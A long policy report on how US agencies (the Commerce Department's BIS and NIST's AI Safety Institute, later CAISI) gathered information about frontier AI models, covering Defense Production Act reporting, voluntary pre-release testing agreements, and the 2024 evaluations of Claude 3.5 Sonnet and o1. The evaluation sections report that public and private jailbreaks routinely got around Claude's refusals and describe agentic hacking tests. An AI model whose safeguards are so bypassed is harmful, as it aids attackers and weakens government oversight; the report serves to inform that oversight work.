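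Bush's full statement is less damaging to Biden than the quotation. Bush was objecting to one new program, a database on the defense industry that Congress had ordered in section 722. He told agencies to gather data for it voluntarily, and not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods "without the specific approval of the President." He let agencies keep using section 705 for other programs. Biden's order was not about the 1992 database, and it was itself a president's specific approval. Bush also did not suggest that the law forbade compulsory surveys. He listed the government's powers under section 705, including warrants to inspect business premises, and chose not to use them for the database.

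Congress evidently did not think that information about the industrial base had to come in snapshots. Section 722 required a "systematic continuous procedure" to collect information for the database about whether American industry could supply critical components and technology. In the same law, Congress declared that agencies responsible for buying defense equipment should "continuously assess" the defense industry in peacetime. BIS used similar language in 2024 when it said that rapid advances in AI required an "ongoing assessment."

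This evidence is limited because the policy did not directly address BIS, which does not buy defense equipment, and because Congress later replaced section 722 with a provision on a different subject. A critic could also argue that Congress would not have needed a special section for continuous collection if section 705 already allowed it. But Bush assumed that officials could use section 705 to fill the new database, and Congress did not have to give them a new power to compel answers.

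The wording of section 705 also favors the government. The section allows regulations, which normally apply until repealed, and record-keeping duties, which make little sense if they last only a day. BIS could also have sent the same companies a new survey every three months. If each survey would have been lawful, a rule that scheduled them would have changed the paperwork more than the burden.

BIS normally surveys an industry when another agency asks it to, but the president ordered the AI survey. The critics seem to have missed this further departure from custom. It probably made no legal difference, since the power is originally the president's, but it made the survey look more like White House policy than a study the military needed.

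A court might have upheld the quarterly rule even if it found the rule novel. Novelty would have mattered more if the judges had applied a doctrine that treats it as a warning sign.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity companies from coal toward gas and renewable energy, and the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given it that power. The majority thought it suspicious that the agency had found a sweeping new authority in an old statute, especially after Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program.

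Mehra saw the same pattern in the AI order. The Defense Production Act dated from 1950, Biden was using it on a new industry, and Congress was still debating what to do. She counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress. State legislators introduced 694 more in 2024, of which 80 became law. She had no figure for the cost of compliance but expected it to be significant, because companies would have to hire specialists and might have to delay products.

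The comparison with *West Virginia* is weak on cost. The EPA estimated that its plan would cost billions of dollars and close dozens of coal plants. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Even at $1,000 an hour, that is $5 million a year, shared among some of the richest companies in the world.

BIS's rule also left companies free to do what they liked once they had reported. The EPA had wanted to change how the country generated its electricity, whereas BIS wanted information, which Congress had expressly authorized the president to obtain. The more directly a statute authorizes an action, the less reason a court has to apply the major questions doctrine.

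Mehra herself mentioned two further difficulties. First, the Supreme Court had used the doctrine mainly against agencies' regulations, and she said only that it was "not inconceivable" that courts would extend it to an executive order. This would not have protected BIS for long, because a final quarterly rule would have been an ordinary agency regulation. Second, courts defer more on foreign affairs and national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* in 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travelers from several countries without applying the doctrine, and Mehra expected similar deference for an AI order aimed at foreign threats.

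The major questions doctrine was still the government's largest risk. Judges have no formula for deciding which questions are "major," and AI was an important political subject. A judge who saw the reports as the first stage of a licensing system might have demanded clearer authority than one who looked only at the 5,000-hour reporting burden. Chilson encouraged the first view by telling the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that the order contained no "limiting principle," and that presidents might next demand secrets from any emerging industry. The Act's definition of national defense does set a limit, though a broad one.

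Chilson's most basic argument was that the Act "simply cannot shortcut" lawmaking by Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, replied that Congress was failing to do its job. He said it had passed only 31 laws that term, half of them naming post offices, and argued that when one branch of government does not act, another has to fill the vacuum.

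Connolly's reply was legally wrong, since a president does not gain powers when Congress fails to pass a bill. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, Truman also believed he had to act, as a strike threatened the wartime supply of weapons, but he lost because no statute authorized his action. Mehra was right to cite the case to show that courts need not accept a president's opinion of his own authority.

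But the same case helped Biden. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in it that a president's authority is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will, and courts still use his opinion as their main guide to presidential power. Truman chose not to use the seizure procedures that Congress had provided, including one in the Defense Production Act. Biden relied on a section of that Act whose text covers what he asked for. His defenders would have done better to argue that Congress had already authorized the reports than to complain that it had done nothing.

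### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Critics raised two different First Amendment concerns and tended to treat them as one.

The critics talked more about censorship. At the hearing, Thierer warned of "jawboning," in which officials informally pressure companies to suppress opinions. Chilson thought that people might avoid saying things to an AI system if they expected the government to see the results. The state attorneys general had made a similar complaint about disinformation. These objections concern what officials might do with the reports. If BIS had threatened a company over its chatbot's political opinions, the company could have sued over the threat, but the possibility of such a threat does not make it unlawful for BIS to ask how well the company guards its model weights.

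Huddleston told the committee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming," but section 4.2 of the order required them only to report the results of their own tests.

The other worry is that the reports would have forced companies to tell the government things they might prefer to keep private. Tax returns, census forms and the accounts that public companies file with financial regulators also require such disclosures, and courts have generally let the government collect facts of this sort. BIS's questions about the size of a training run, the location of a computing cluster or the score on a test were mostly factual, and BIS promised to keep the answers confidential.

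The government has a weaker case when it makes a company express an opinion. On September 4, 2024, five days before BIS announced its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges objected that this made the companies take positions on contested political subjects. California also published the reports, whereas BIS would have kept companies' answers secret.

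Red-team testing could have led BIS into similar trouble. BIS's definition of red-teaming in the Federal Register gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as examples of what testers look for. Whether a model can produce a working cyberattack is a question of fact, but a company that had to report whether its model's answers were discriminatory would have been making a political judgment. BIS could have avoided the problem by limiting the reports to weapons, cyberattacks and model security, which also had the clearest link to defense.

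### Why no court decided

As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit challenging section 4.2. No one seems to have filed one before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the foundation's suit for documents was apparently the only lawsuit from the dispute.

The people who objected most would have had trouble suing, because a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury of its own, and neither the 20 states nor the free-market groups had to answer the survey. The companies that did have to answer had little reason to fight it, given their earlier promises, and refusing would have meant publicly defending their decision to withhold safety tests. Industry groups argued about the survey's burden instead. SIIA, the software association, supported the order's general approach and said BIS's experience with export controls was an important reason to give it the work.

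The quarterly reporting rule might have drawn a legal challenge from a new opponent, such as a cloud provider that had made no promises to the White House. But BIS never issued a final version, and courts normally don't review a rule until it is final.

Mehra's paper appeared the month Trump took office, and she suggested that he replace section 4.2 with an order confined to defense. He revoked Biden's order without issuing such a replacement, so the limits of the Act remained unsettled. Lawyers were arguing about them again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. That month, Rozenshtein (2026) found in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways."

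## What could NIST's institute obtain by agreement?

The AI Safety Institute could stay out of the dispute over the Defense Production Act because it asked companies for access to their models instead of requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024, and by the end of the year the institute had tested a new model from each company before its public release.

### The terms of the first agreements

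The institute signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do together and is usually not an enforceable contract. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these two as "non-legally binding." Neither side could have sued if, for example, Anthropic had held back a model or the institute had been too busy to test one.

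NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published on August 29, 2024, outlines the agreements. The institute would receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure what models can do and to reduce the risks they pose. It also planned to work with the British government's AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

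NIST's outline omits most of the terms a lawyer would look for. It doesn't define a "major" model, so a company may have been free to decide which of its models qualified. It also doesn't specify a minimum testing period or whether a company had to wait for the results before releasing the model. NIST described the institute's suggestions as feedback, which a company could presumably ignore.

The memorandums may have settled some of these points, but NIST kept the texts private. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities," according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore do not know how much notice a party had to give before leaving, or which results the institute had to keep confidential. Leaving was probably easy, since a party to a nonbinding arrangement can stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service noted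 in July 2026 that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI still had some legal protection beyond the institute's discretion, because a federal criminal statute forbids officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, regardless of the terms of any memorandum.

For joint research, NIST's testers have also used a firmer kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement. Congress authorized federal laboratories to sign these with outside partners, and they typically settle who owns any resulting inventions. NIST lists one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. These agreements bind only those who sign them, so the institute could not use one to make an unwilling developer cooperate.

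### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In November 2024 the institute published the results of its first pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had come out on October 22. In December it published results for OpenAI's o1, which had come out on December 5. The British institute took part in both evaluations, and each institute ran its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these models, so the scores now matter mainly as evidence of what the institute could do with its access.

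The institutes did not disclose how many days of access they had. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mention only a "limited period." The testers gave each company their findings before the release, but the public did not get them until four weeks after the release of Claude and 13 days after that of o1.

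The testers sent the models prompts and studied the output. In many tests they set the model up as an agent, a program that takes a series of steps toward a goal. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the step limit.

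US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that, in evaluating o1, the American testers gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker would also need only one success. With a single attempt, o1 solved 35% of the challenges on average, and with ten it solved 45%.

Before the real tests, staff practiced on a separate set of tasks and fixed faults in their own software and prompts. A badly prepared test can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Practice was especially useful for o1, because the early version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its answers. The testers added simple ways for it to recover, and warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards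 OpenAI planned for the public release. A company could therefore keep its promise and still hand over a model that differed from the one it later sold.

The institutes compared each model with similar ones already on the market. The table shows each model's main scores, with the best comparison model's score next to each.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
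|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the second row, 100% means the largest improvement that people had achieved on the same tasks. The other rows give the share of tasks solved.

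Most of these gaps are small. Claude solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes reported their scores with a standard error, which measures how much a result might vary with a different choice of tasks. For a score of 35% on 40 tasks, it is about 7.5 percentage points, so a difference of one challenge isn't meaningful evidence that either model is better. The result for o1 is a little stronger. It solved 18 challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved.

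Some of the scores do not fit together well. The comparison models for o1 included the upgraded Claude, which had scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks a month earlier, yet the best comparison score in the o1 test was 49%. Either the institute left Claude out of that test or the same model did much worse the second time. In the British hacking results, NIST's summary gives o1 36% and the best comparison model 46% on "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, but the technical report gives both 46%.

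The biology tests were more informative. The American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. On its own, Claude scored well below human experts in most categories, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it software for analyzing biological data. A company that tested only the model would have underestimated what a user with the right tools could do. The British institute kept its biology findings private.

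The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks," prompts written to get around such refusals, and most of them worked. The British testers used public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic was free to release the model anyway, and it did. NIST's summary notes that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and it does not mention any change Anthropic made in response.

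In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release." This was partly scientific caution, since the tests were short and covered few subjects. They also cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so an attacker willing to spend more might have got more out of the model. The warning also fitted the US institute's legal position, because it had no power to approve or delay a release.

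Anyone could have run much of the American institute's testing once the models were released, since its hacking challenges, biology questions and jailbreaks were all public. The answers to public tests may also be in a model's training data. The British institute had less of this problem because it had written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges itself. The American institute's particular advantage was its access to experts across the government. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and from the cybersecurity agency CISA read the records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

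The company could still publish as little as it liked. The safety document OpenAI issued with o1 mentioned the government's tests but left out the results.

### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he had called for in his executive order a year earlier. The memorandum is addressed to the vice president, cabinet secretaries and other officials, and it could direct government agencies but not companies.

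In section 3.3 of the memorandum, Biden made the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers" for "voluntary unclassified" testing, as quoted in the Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the tests were to focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI systems to act on their own.

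The word "unclassified" limited the institute to testing for dangerous knowledge that was already public. Work that depended on government secrets belonged to other agencies. The White House wanted the two kinds of work to inform each other. In a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, it promised "strengthened and streamlined" ways for the institute to work with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy.

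The institute would also warn developers about dangerous models. ASIS's *How the Biden administration memo affects private sector*, an article from an association of security professionals, quotes the procedure. If the institute or another agency found that someone could use a dual-use foundation model to significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. For example, if the Department of Energy learned that a chatbot gave accurate advice on a nuclear device, the institute would tell the company, with which it already worked. The company could then decide what to do, and the government would need some other legal power to make it act.

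Critics immediately noticed the lack of an enforceable requirement. The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience, at George Mason University, warned that without one, companies would weigh the benefits of taking part against competitive pressure, and some might stay away. It called for "appropriate carrots and sticks." The memorandum offered some incentives, chiefly access to the government's experts, but no penalties.

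The prediction held up for some time. The Commerce Department did not announce a testing agreement with another leading developer until May 2026.

### Why companies signed

Officials talked most about the government's expertise as the attraction for developers. A developer cannot easily judge the accuracy of a model's answer about a weapon when the correct answer is classified. Officials with security clearances can, and they can sometimes warn a company that an answer is dangerous without explaining why. The NSA specialists who read o1's hacking records offered similar help, because they know how real attackers work and a company's own testers may not.

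A government test could also reassure customers. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this case at an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025. He said people would want to know, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He also said, "And we're not going to regulate it." The institute's testers were more careful, as their warning about the Claude results shows, but a company could still tell customers that government experts had examined its model.

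The companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including through a controversial bill in California. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at a national level." OpenAI had opposed the California bill partly by arguing that the federal government should handle such matters, so his remark was probably about more than testing. Still, the timing is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, and both companies had other reasons to sign. In 2023 they had promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, and NIST presented the agreements as building on those promises.

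A company gave up little by agreeing. It had to commit some staff time, accept a small risk of a leak, and hear an outside opinion that it could keep private. Under the agreement, it kept control over when to release its model.

Companies that did not sign faced no penalty. Google and Microsoft had made the same White House promises in 2023 but did not sign agreements in 2024, and they kept releasing models. Any company that crossed the thresholds still had to answer BIS's survey. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. Both rounds of signing thus took place while the industry faced possible compulsory rules.

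The government's testers did not need an agreement with every developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models, so the testers could download them and run any test they liked, but only after the models were released.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, because they depended on the companies' consent and on the institute's ordinary authority, as a measurement agency, to do research with industry. The new administration had to decide what it wanted from the agreements.

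In June, Lutnick announced a plan to "reform" the institute into CAISI, which would stay inside NIST, according to NIST (2025) slides for its staff and advisers. The Commerce Department's list of tasks for the new center, as SSTI reported it, again included voluntary agreements with developers. The department also described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, close to the wording of Biden's 2024 memorandum.

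The subjects changed more than the method. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute was to test whether AI systems could act on their own and give guidance on "societal risks" such as using a model to harass or impersonate people, according to the ASIS article. The center's staff are now to focus on "demonstrable risks", according to its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include systems that act on their own, though the wording does not exclude them.

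Lutnick also gave the center the new tasks of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) in foreign models, and checking whether those models spread foreign propaganda. The center must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, an unusual duty for scientists who test that technology.

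### Tests and agreements in 2025 and 2026

The center applied its new instructions to DeepSeek first. On September 30, 2025, NIST published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models under a headline that mentioned "shortcomings and risks." A second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on May 1, 2026. The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) described the work on DeepSeek as research on "significant security vulnerabilities" that helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, clearly valued these reports as a help in competing with China. But a business deciding whether to use a free Chinese model also needs this kind of information, which DeepSeek had little reason to supply.

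Four days later, on May 5, the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allowed the government to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward and do related research, according to Axios. The center had also renegotiated its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* quotes the center's new director, Chris Fall, who said the expanded collaborations would help the center "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment." The renegotiation shows that a new administration could ask for different terms without a new law or regulation, though it needed the companies to accept them.

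By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST had published detailed results for only a few models, so most of this work remained unknown to the public. ExecutiveGov also reported that developers often gave the center models with reduced safeguards, or none, for national security tests.

Access to models without their safeguards may be the most valuable thing the center has obtained. When a normal chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could give the answer. Without the safeguards, the tester can measure what information the underlying model can provide, and so what an attacker could get from it with a successful jailbreak or stolen weights. In the 2024 tests, the institute had to break through Claude's safeguards. No company would want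 to hand over a version without safeguards under compulsion, and it's doubtful that section 705 would let BIS require it.

NIST's list of the center's work includes a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. This gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate, since the government is also a customer.

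Even so, the arrangements with developers looked fragile within weeks. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and none of the companies is known to have withdrawn. But the page had been one of the few public records of the agreements, whose terms were unpublished.

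### The limits of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had reined in the center. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's June 2 executive order. That order made other agencies mainly responsible for measuring the most advanced models' hacking abilities in a classified process.

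The *Journal*'s sources were anonymous, and most later accounts of the pause are based on its article, so they add little independent evidence. Budd's letter is firmer evidence that something had happened, because a senator from the president's own party put his concern on the record. Writing on June 26 to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, he referred only to "reports" that the center had received an order to "cease" publishing, which would go further than a pause.

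Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to its new role. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the leading companies had come to trust NIST's experts. He asked the two officials to let the center continue its work alongside the other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible." He did not threaten legislation.

There are good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed report on how a model found a new software flaw could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may share more if they know that results will stay private. But neither reason requires keeping every result private. The 2024 reports gave scores and methods without instructions for an attack, and the British institute had withheld its biology findings while publishing the rest.

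The center has continued to publish some work, although the Associated Press wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that it had "stopped publishing its research." NIST's own list contains several later items, including assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026, and an account of a joint exercise with the British institute. The center also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. A draft on measuring "uplift," meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it, is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

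The most likely explanation is that the limit applied mainly to findings about American companies' models. Z.ai publishes its weights, so the center could report on its models without revealing confidential company information or embarrassing an American developer. No official seems to have described the limit this way, and the pause may have changed over the summer. But if this explanation is correct, the public has been learning more about the Chinese models that the center can test without permission than about the American ones it can test only by agreement.

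The center changed directors repeatedly during the same months. In April the administration removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall, his successor, resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with the department, according to a report by the news site The Information that Reuters relayed. This helps explain why Budd addressed his letter to them and sent Lutnick a copy. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was one reason to bring the center's leaders closer.

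People outside the government disagree about whether this helps. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has urged policymakers to give the center more.

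## What could each office learn, and what could neither demand?

Together, BIS and the institute could learn a great deal about a model if its developer had tested it carefully and was willing to cooperate, but much less if neither was true.

The table compares the two offices' powers in late 2024. The BIS column assumes that BIS had adopted its proposed rule. Without the rule, BIS could have asked the same questions by sending another survey.

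| | BIS | NIST's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Could require them for runs above 10²⁶ operations | Only what a company chose to mention |
| Security of model weights | Could require a description | Could ask, with no right to an answer |
| The company's own test results | Could require them | Could ask, with no right to an answer |
| Direct access to the model | No clear power, and BIS never tried | Before release, only with the company's agreement |
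| Right to publish | Could publish overall findings, but not a company's confidential answers | Could publish its own findings, within the unpublished terms of its agreements |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

A questionnaire can cover things that no test of a model would reveal. MIRI suggested that BIS ask companies how they would shut down a dangerous model and who could give the order, whether they had recently had security incidents or near misses, and what they expected their future models to be able to do. But BIS would have had to rely on the companies' own answers for most of this. The institute could run a model to check a company's claims about it.

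Neither office could stop a release. Bullock and colleagues considered whether existing laws could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, and their short answer was "no." They thought the president might in theory use Title I of the Defense Production Act to make a company put other work ahead of a dangerous model, but called this "unprecedentedly aggressive." BIS could require licenses for some software exports, but its rules generally don't cover software published for anyone to use.

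In a January 2024 story in The Independent, Buchanan said that "companies need to meet that bar" of safety before a release, but neither office could enforce that standard.

### An invented company

Suppose Biden's order had stayed in force and BIS had adopted its proposed rule unchanged. An invented company, Larkmoor, plans to train a chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the reporting threshold. It rents its computers, has signed no agreement with the institute and has few safety staff.

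On April 15 Larkmoor notifies BIS of the run, which will start on June 1. The institute will know about the run only if BIS or Larkmoor tells it.

By late May, Larkmoor has answered BIS's first questions and disclosed that 40 employees will be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval. BIS has learned of this weakness before the weights exist, when it is easiest to fix, but it cannot order Larkmoor to fix it. Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, a law firm's summary, describes the rule's method as "collecting data." If officials doubted an answer, they could demand records or sworn testimony under section 705. Larkmoor would therefore take a serious risk by lying about its security, but BIS could not punish it for poor security.

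The training takes about 70 days on a cluster at BIS's threshold running at a third of its theoretical speed, and ends around August 9. At the end of August, Larkmoor's staff give the model a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and it refuses to answer most of them. They do not test whether it can hack computers, help with chemical weapons or copy itself. The institute, which has seen Larkmoor's advertisements, asks for early access. Larkmoor says it has no time, and releases the model on September 15.

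BIS still does not have the biology result. Larkmoor had not yet tested the model when it answered the questions that followed its July notice, and BIS's next questions follow the October notice. The result therefore reaches BIS in mid-November, two months after the release. BIS could have sent a separate survey in September. But Buchanan had promised that companies would hand over their results before releasing a model, and the rule's calendar did not guarantee that.

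BIS also learns little from the result, because refusals do not show what the model knows. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), the nonprofit METR advised BIS to ask for more detail about studies of how much a model helps people plan an attack. Companies would report how long the participants had, how experienced they were, and whether the model had been trained not to refuse. BIS would need similar details from Larkmoor to interpret its biology result.

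Larkmoor has nothing to report on hacking. BIS now knows that the company has not tested for it, but neither BIS nor Larkmoor knows what hacking the model can do. When BIS announced its proposal, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of its export administration, said it was "developing a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research," according to BIS. In Larkmoor's case, the system would identify only capabilities that the company had tested for.

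After the release, the institute can use the model like any other customer. It runs its 40 hacking challenges and finds that the model solves more of them than any earlier model. It warns Larkmoor, and if it also tells BIS, BIS can include hacking in its next questions to the company. By then the public has had the model for months. The institute still doesn't have a version without safeguards, so nobody in the government knows how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

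If Larkmoor had signed an agreement, the institute might have found the hacking ability in August. Larkmoor could still have released the model on September 15.

### Could BIS have ordered the missing tests?

BIS probably could not have ordered Larkmoor to test its model. Section 705 lets officials obtain information and require reports, but does not mention requiring a company to run an experiment. In the Federal Register, BIS proposed asking for "the results" of a model's performance in red-team testing, and Larkmoor had no results on hacking.

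The limit is not perfectly clear, because ordinary surveys already make companies produce information they did not have. BIS's rules for survey respondents, *15 CFR Part 702*, describe the forecasts it requests as "speculative." A manufacturer might spend hours working out its expected sales for a survey. BIS could similarly have asked Larkmoor for its best estimate of the model's hacking ability, and Larkmoor could have returned an incomplete answer.

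However, Larkmoor's staff could base an estimate on what they already knew, whereas a proper hacking test would need specialists, software and computing time. BIS's rules also let it excuse a company when responding would be impractical. A judge would probably have accepted "we have not tested this" as a complete answer, though this is an inference from the rules, and no court has considered the question.

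Even METR, whose work is testing AI models, did not ask BIS to require tests. It wanted BIS to restore the four dangers listed in the interim rule in Biden's order. BIS had described them in the introduction to its own rule but left them out of the rule's text. METR wanted companies to report on these dangers only where they had "conducted relevant evaluations." It also listed results that BIS could request, from scores on public hacking challenges to surveys of how quickly employees expected AI to improve.

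Compulsory reporting gives companies a small reason to test less, a problem that the published comments do not seem to raise. A company that tests thoroughly will find dangerous abilities and have to report them, while Larkmoor can report one reassuring result. The effect is probably weak, because companies also test to protect their customers and reputation, and a gap in Larkmoor's answers might lead BIS to ask more questions. But BIS generally has to keep the answers confidential, so it could not simply announce that Larkmoor had released a model without testing its hacking ability, and Larkmoor's customers would not know to ask about it.

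### Could the offices share what they knew?

It was unclear whether section 705 let BIS pass confidential answers to another agency, and an unlawful disclosure could be a crime. Without written guidance, BIS's staff had good reason not to share the answers.

METR asked for such guidance so that companies would know how BIS could share their information "internally and externally." IAPS wanted BIS to set criteria for sharing safety information with particular organizations. It also suggested that BIS tag reports on one subject and send them to a chosen recipient for a fixed period. For example, BIS could have sent the institute every answer about biological weapons for a year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the rule as giving BIS a better view of AI development "in coordination with other agencies." But BIS did not propose a procedure for sharing companies' answers.

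No commenter seems to have suggested two simpler options. BIS could have invited each company to send the institute a copy of its answers, since the disclosure rule restricts officials, not companies. The institute could also have sponsored the survey, as the Air Force and NASA had when they joined BIS in surveying the space industry. As a sponsor, it could at least have helped write the questions, even if it never saw an individual company's answers.

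Sharing in the other direction, from the institute to BIS, would have caused more trouble. BIS issues export licenses, and a developer that expected BIS to receive the institute's findings might stop giving the institute early access. BIS can also send its surveys to federal agencies, so in theory it could have used one to demand the institute's test results. There is no sign that BIS considered this, and a single demand could have ended companies' cooperation.

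The two offices could not fully protect companies from both duplicate paperwork and the sharing of their test results. If the institute kept its results from BIS to preserve companies' trust, BIS could ask the companies for the same results. If the institute shared them, companies would have less paperwork but less reason to let it test their models.

No public evidence shows that answers to BIS's survey reached the institute. The clearest official account of what the survey produced is the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), in which officials wrote that companies had "notified the Department of Commerce" of their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The department listed the institute's testing as a separate achievement and did not mention any exchange between the offices.

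BIS could lawfully have shared answers with the institute without saying so publicly, so the lack of an announcement proves little. Raimondo oversaw both offices and could have arranged a private briefing. But the only link officials described publicly was Buchanan's plan to base BIS's questions on the institute's guidance.

### Reasons to keep the offices apart

People tend to speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. An engineer might show the institute's testers an embarrassing failure without worrying that it would affect the company's next export license. Later events fit this argument. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreements of May 2026 let the government test those companies' models in classified environments. The companies had no legal duty to agree. But they had other reasons to cooperate,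 including the prospect of stricter rules, so the agreements do not show that they cooperated because they could speak freely.

The division may also have protected NIST's reputation for neutrality. Companies use NIST's guidelines because they find them useful. If the same staff had also collected compulsory reports, companies would have had reason to treat each new guideline as a draft regulation and have their lawyers negotiate the wording. Cruz already suspected that Biden was using BIS's reports to enforce NIST's advice. None of the comments on BIS's proposal discussed here makes this argument about neutrality. But METR asked BIS to refer to the institute's guidance in the rule, which would have made the reports more consistent but brought NIST closer to enforcement.

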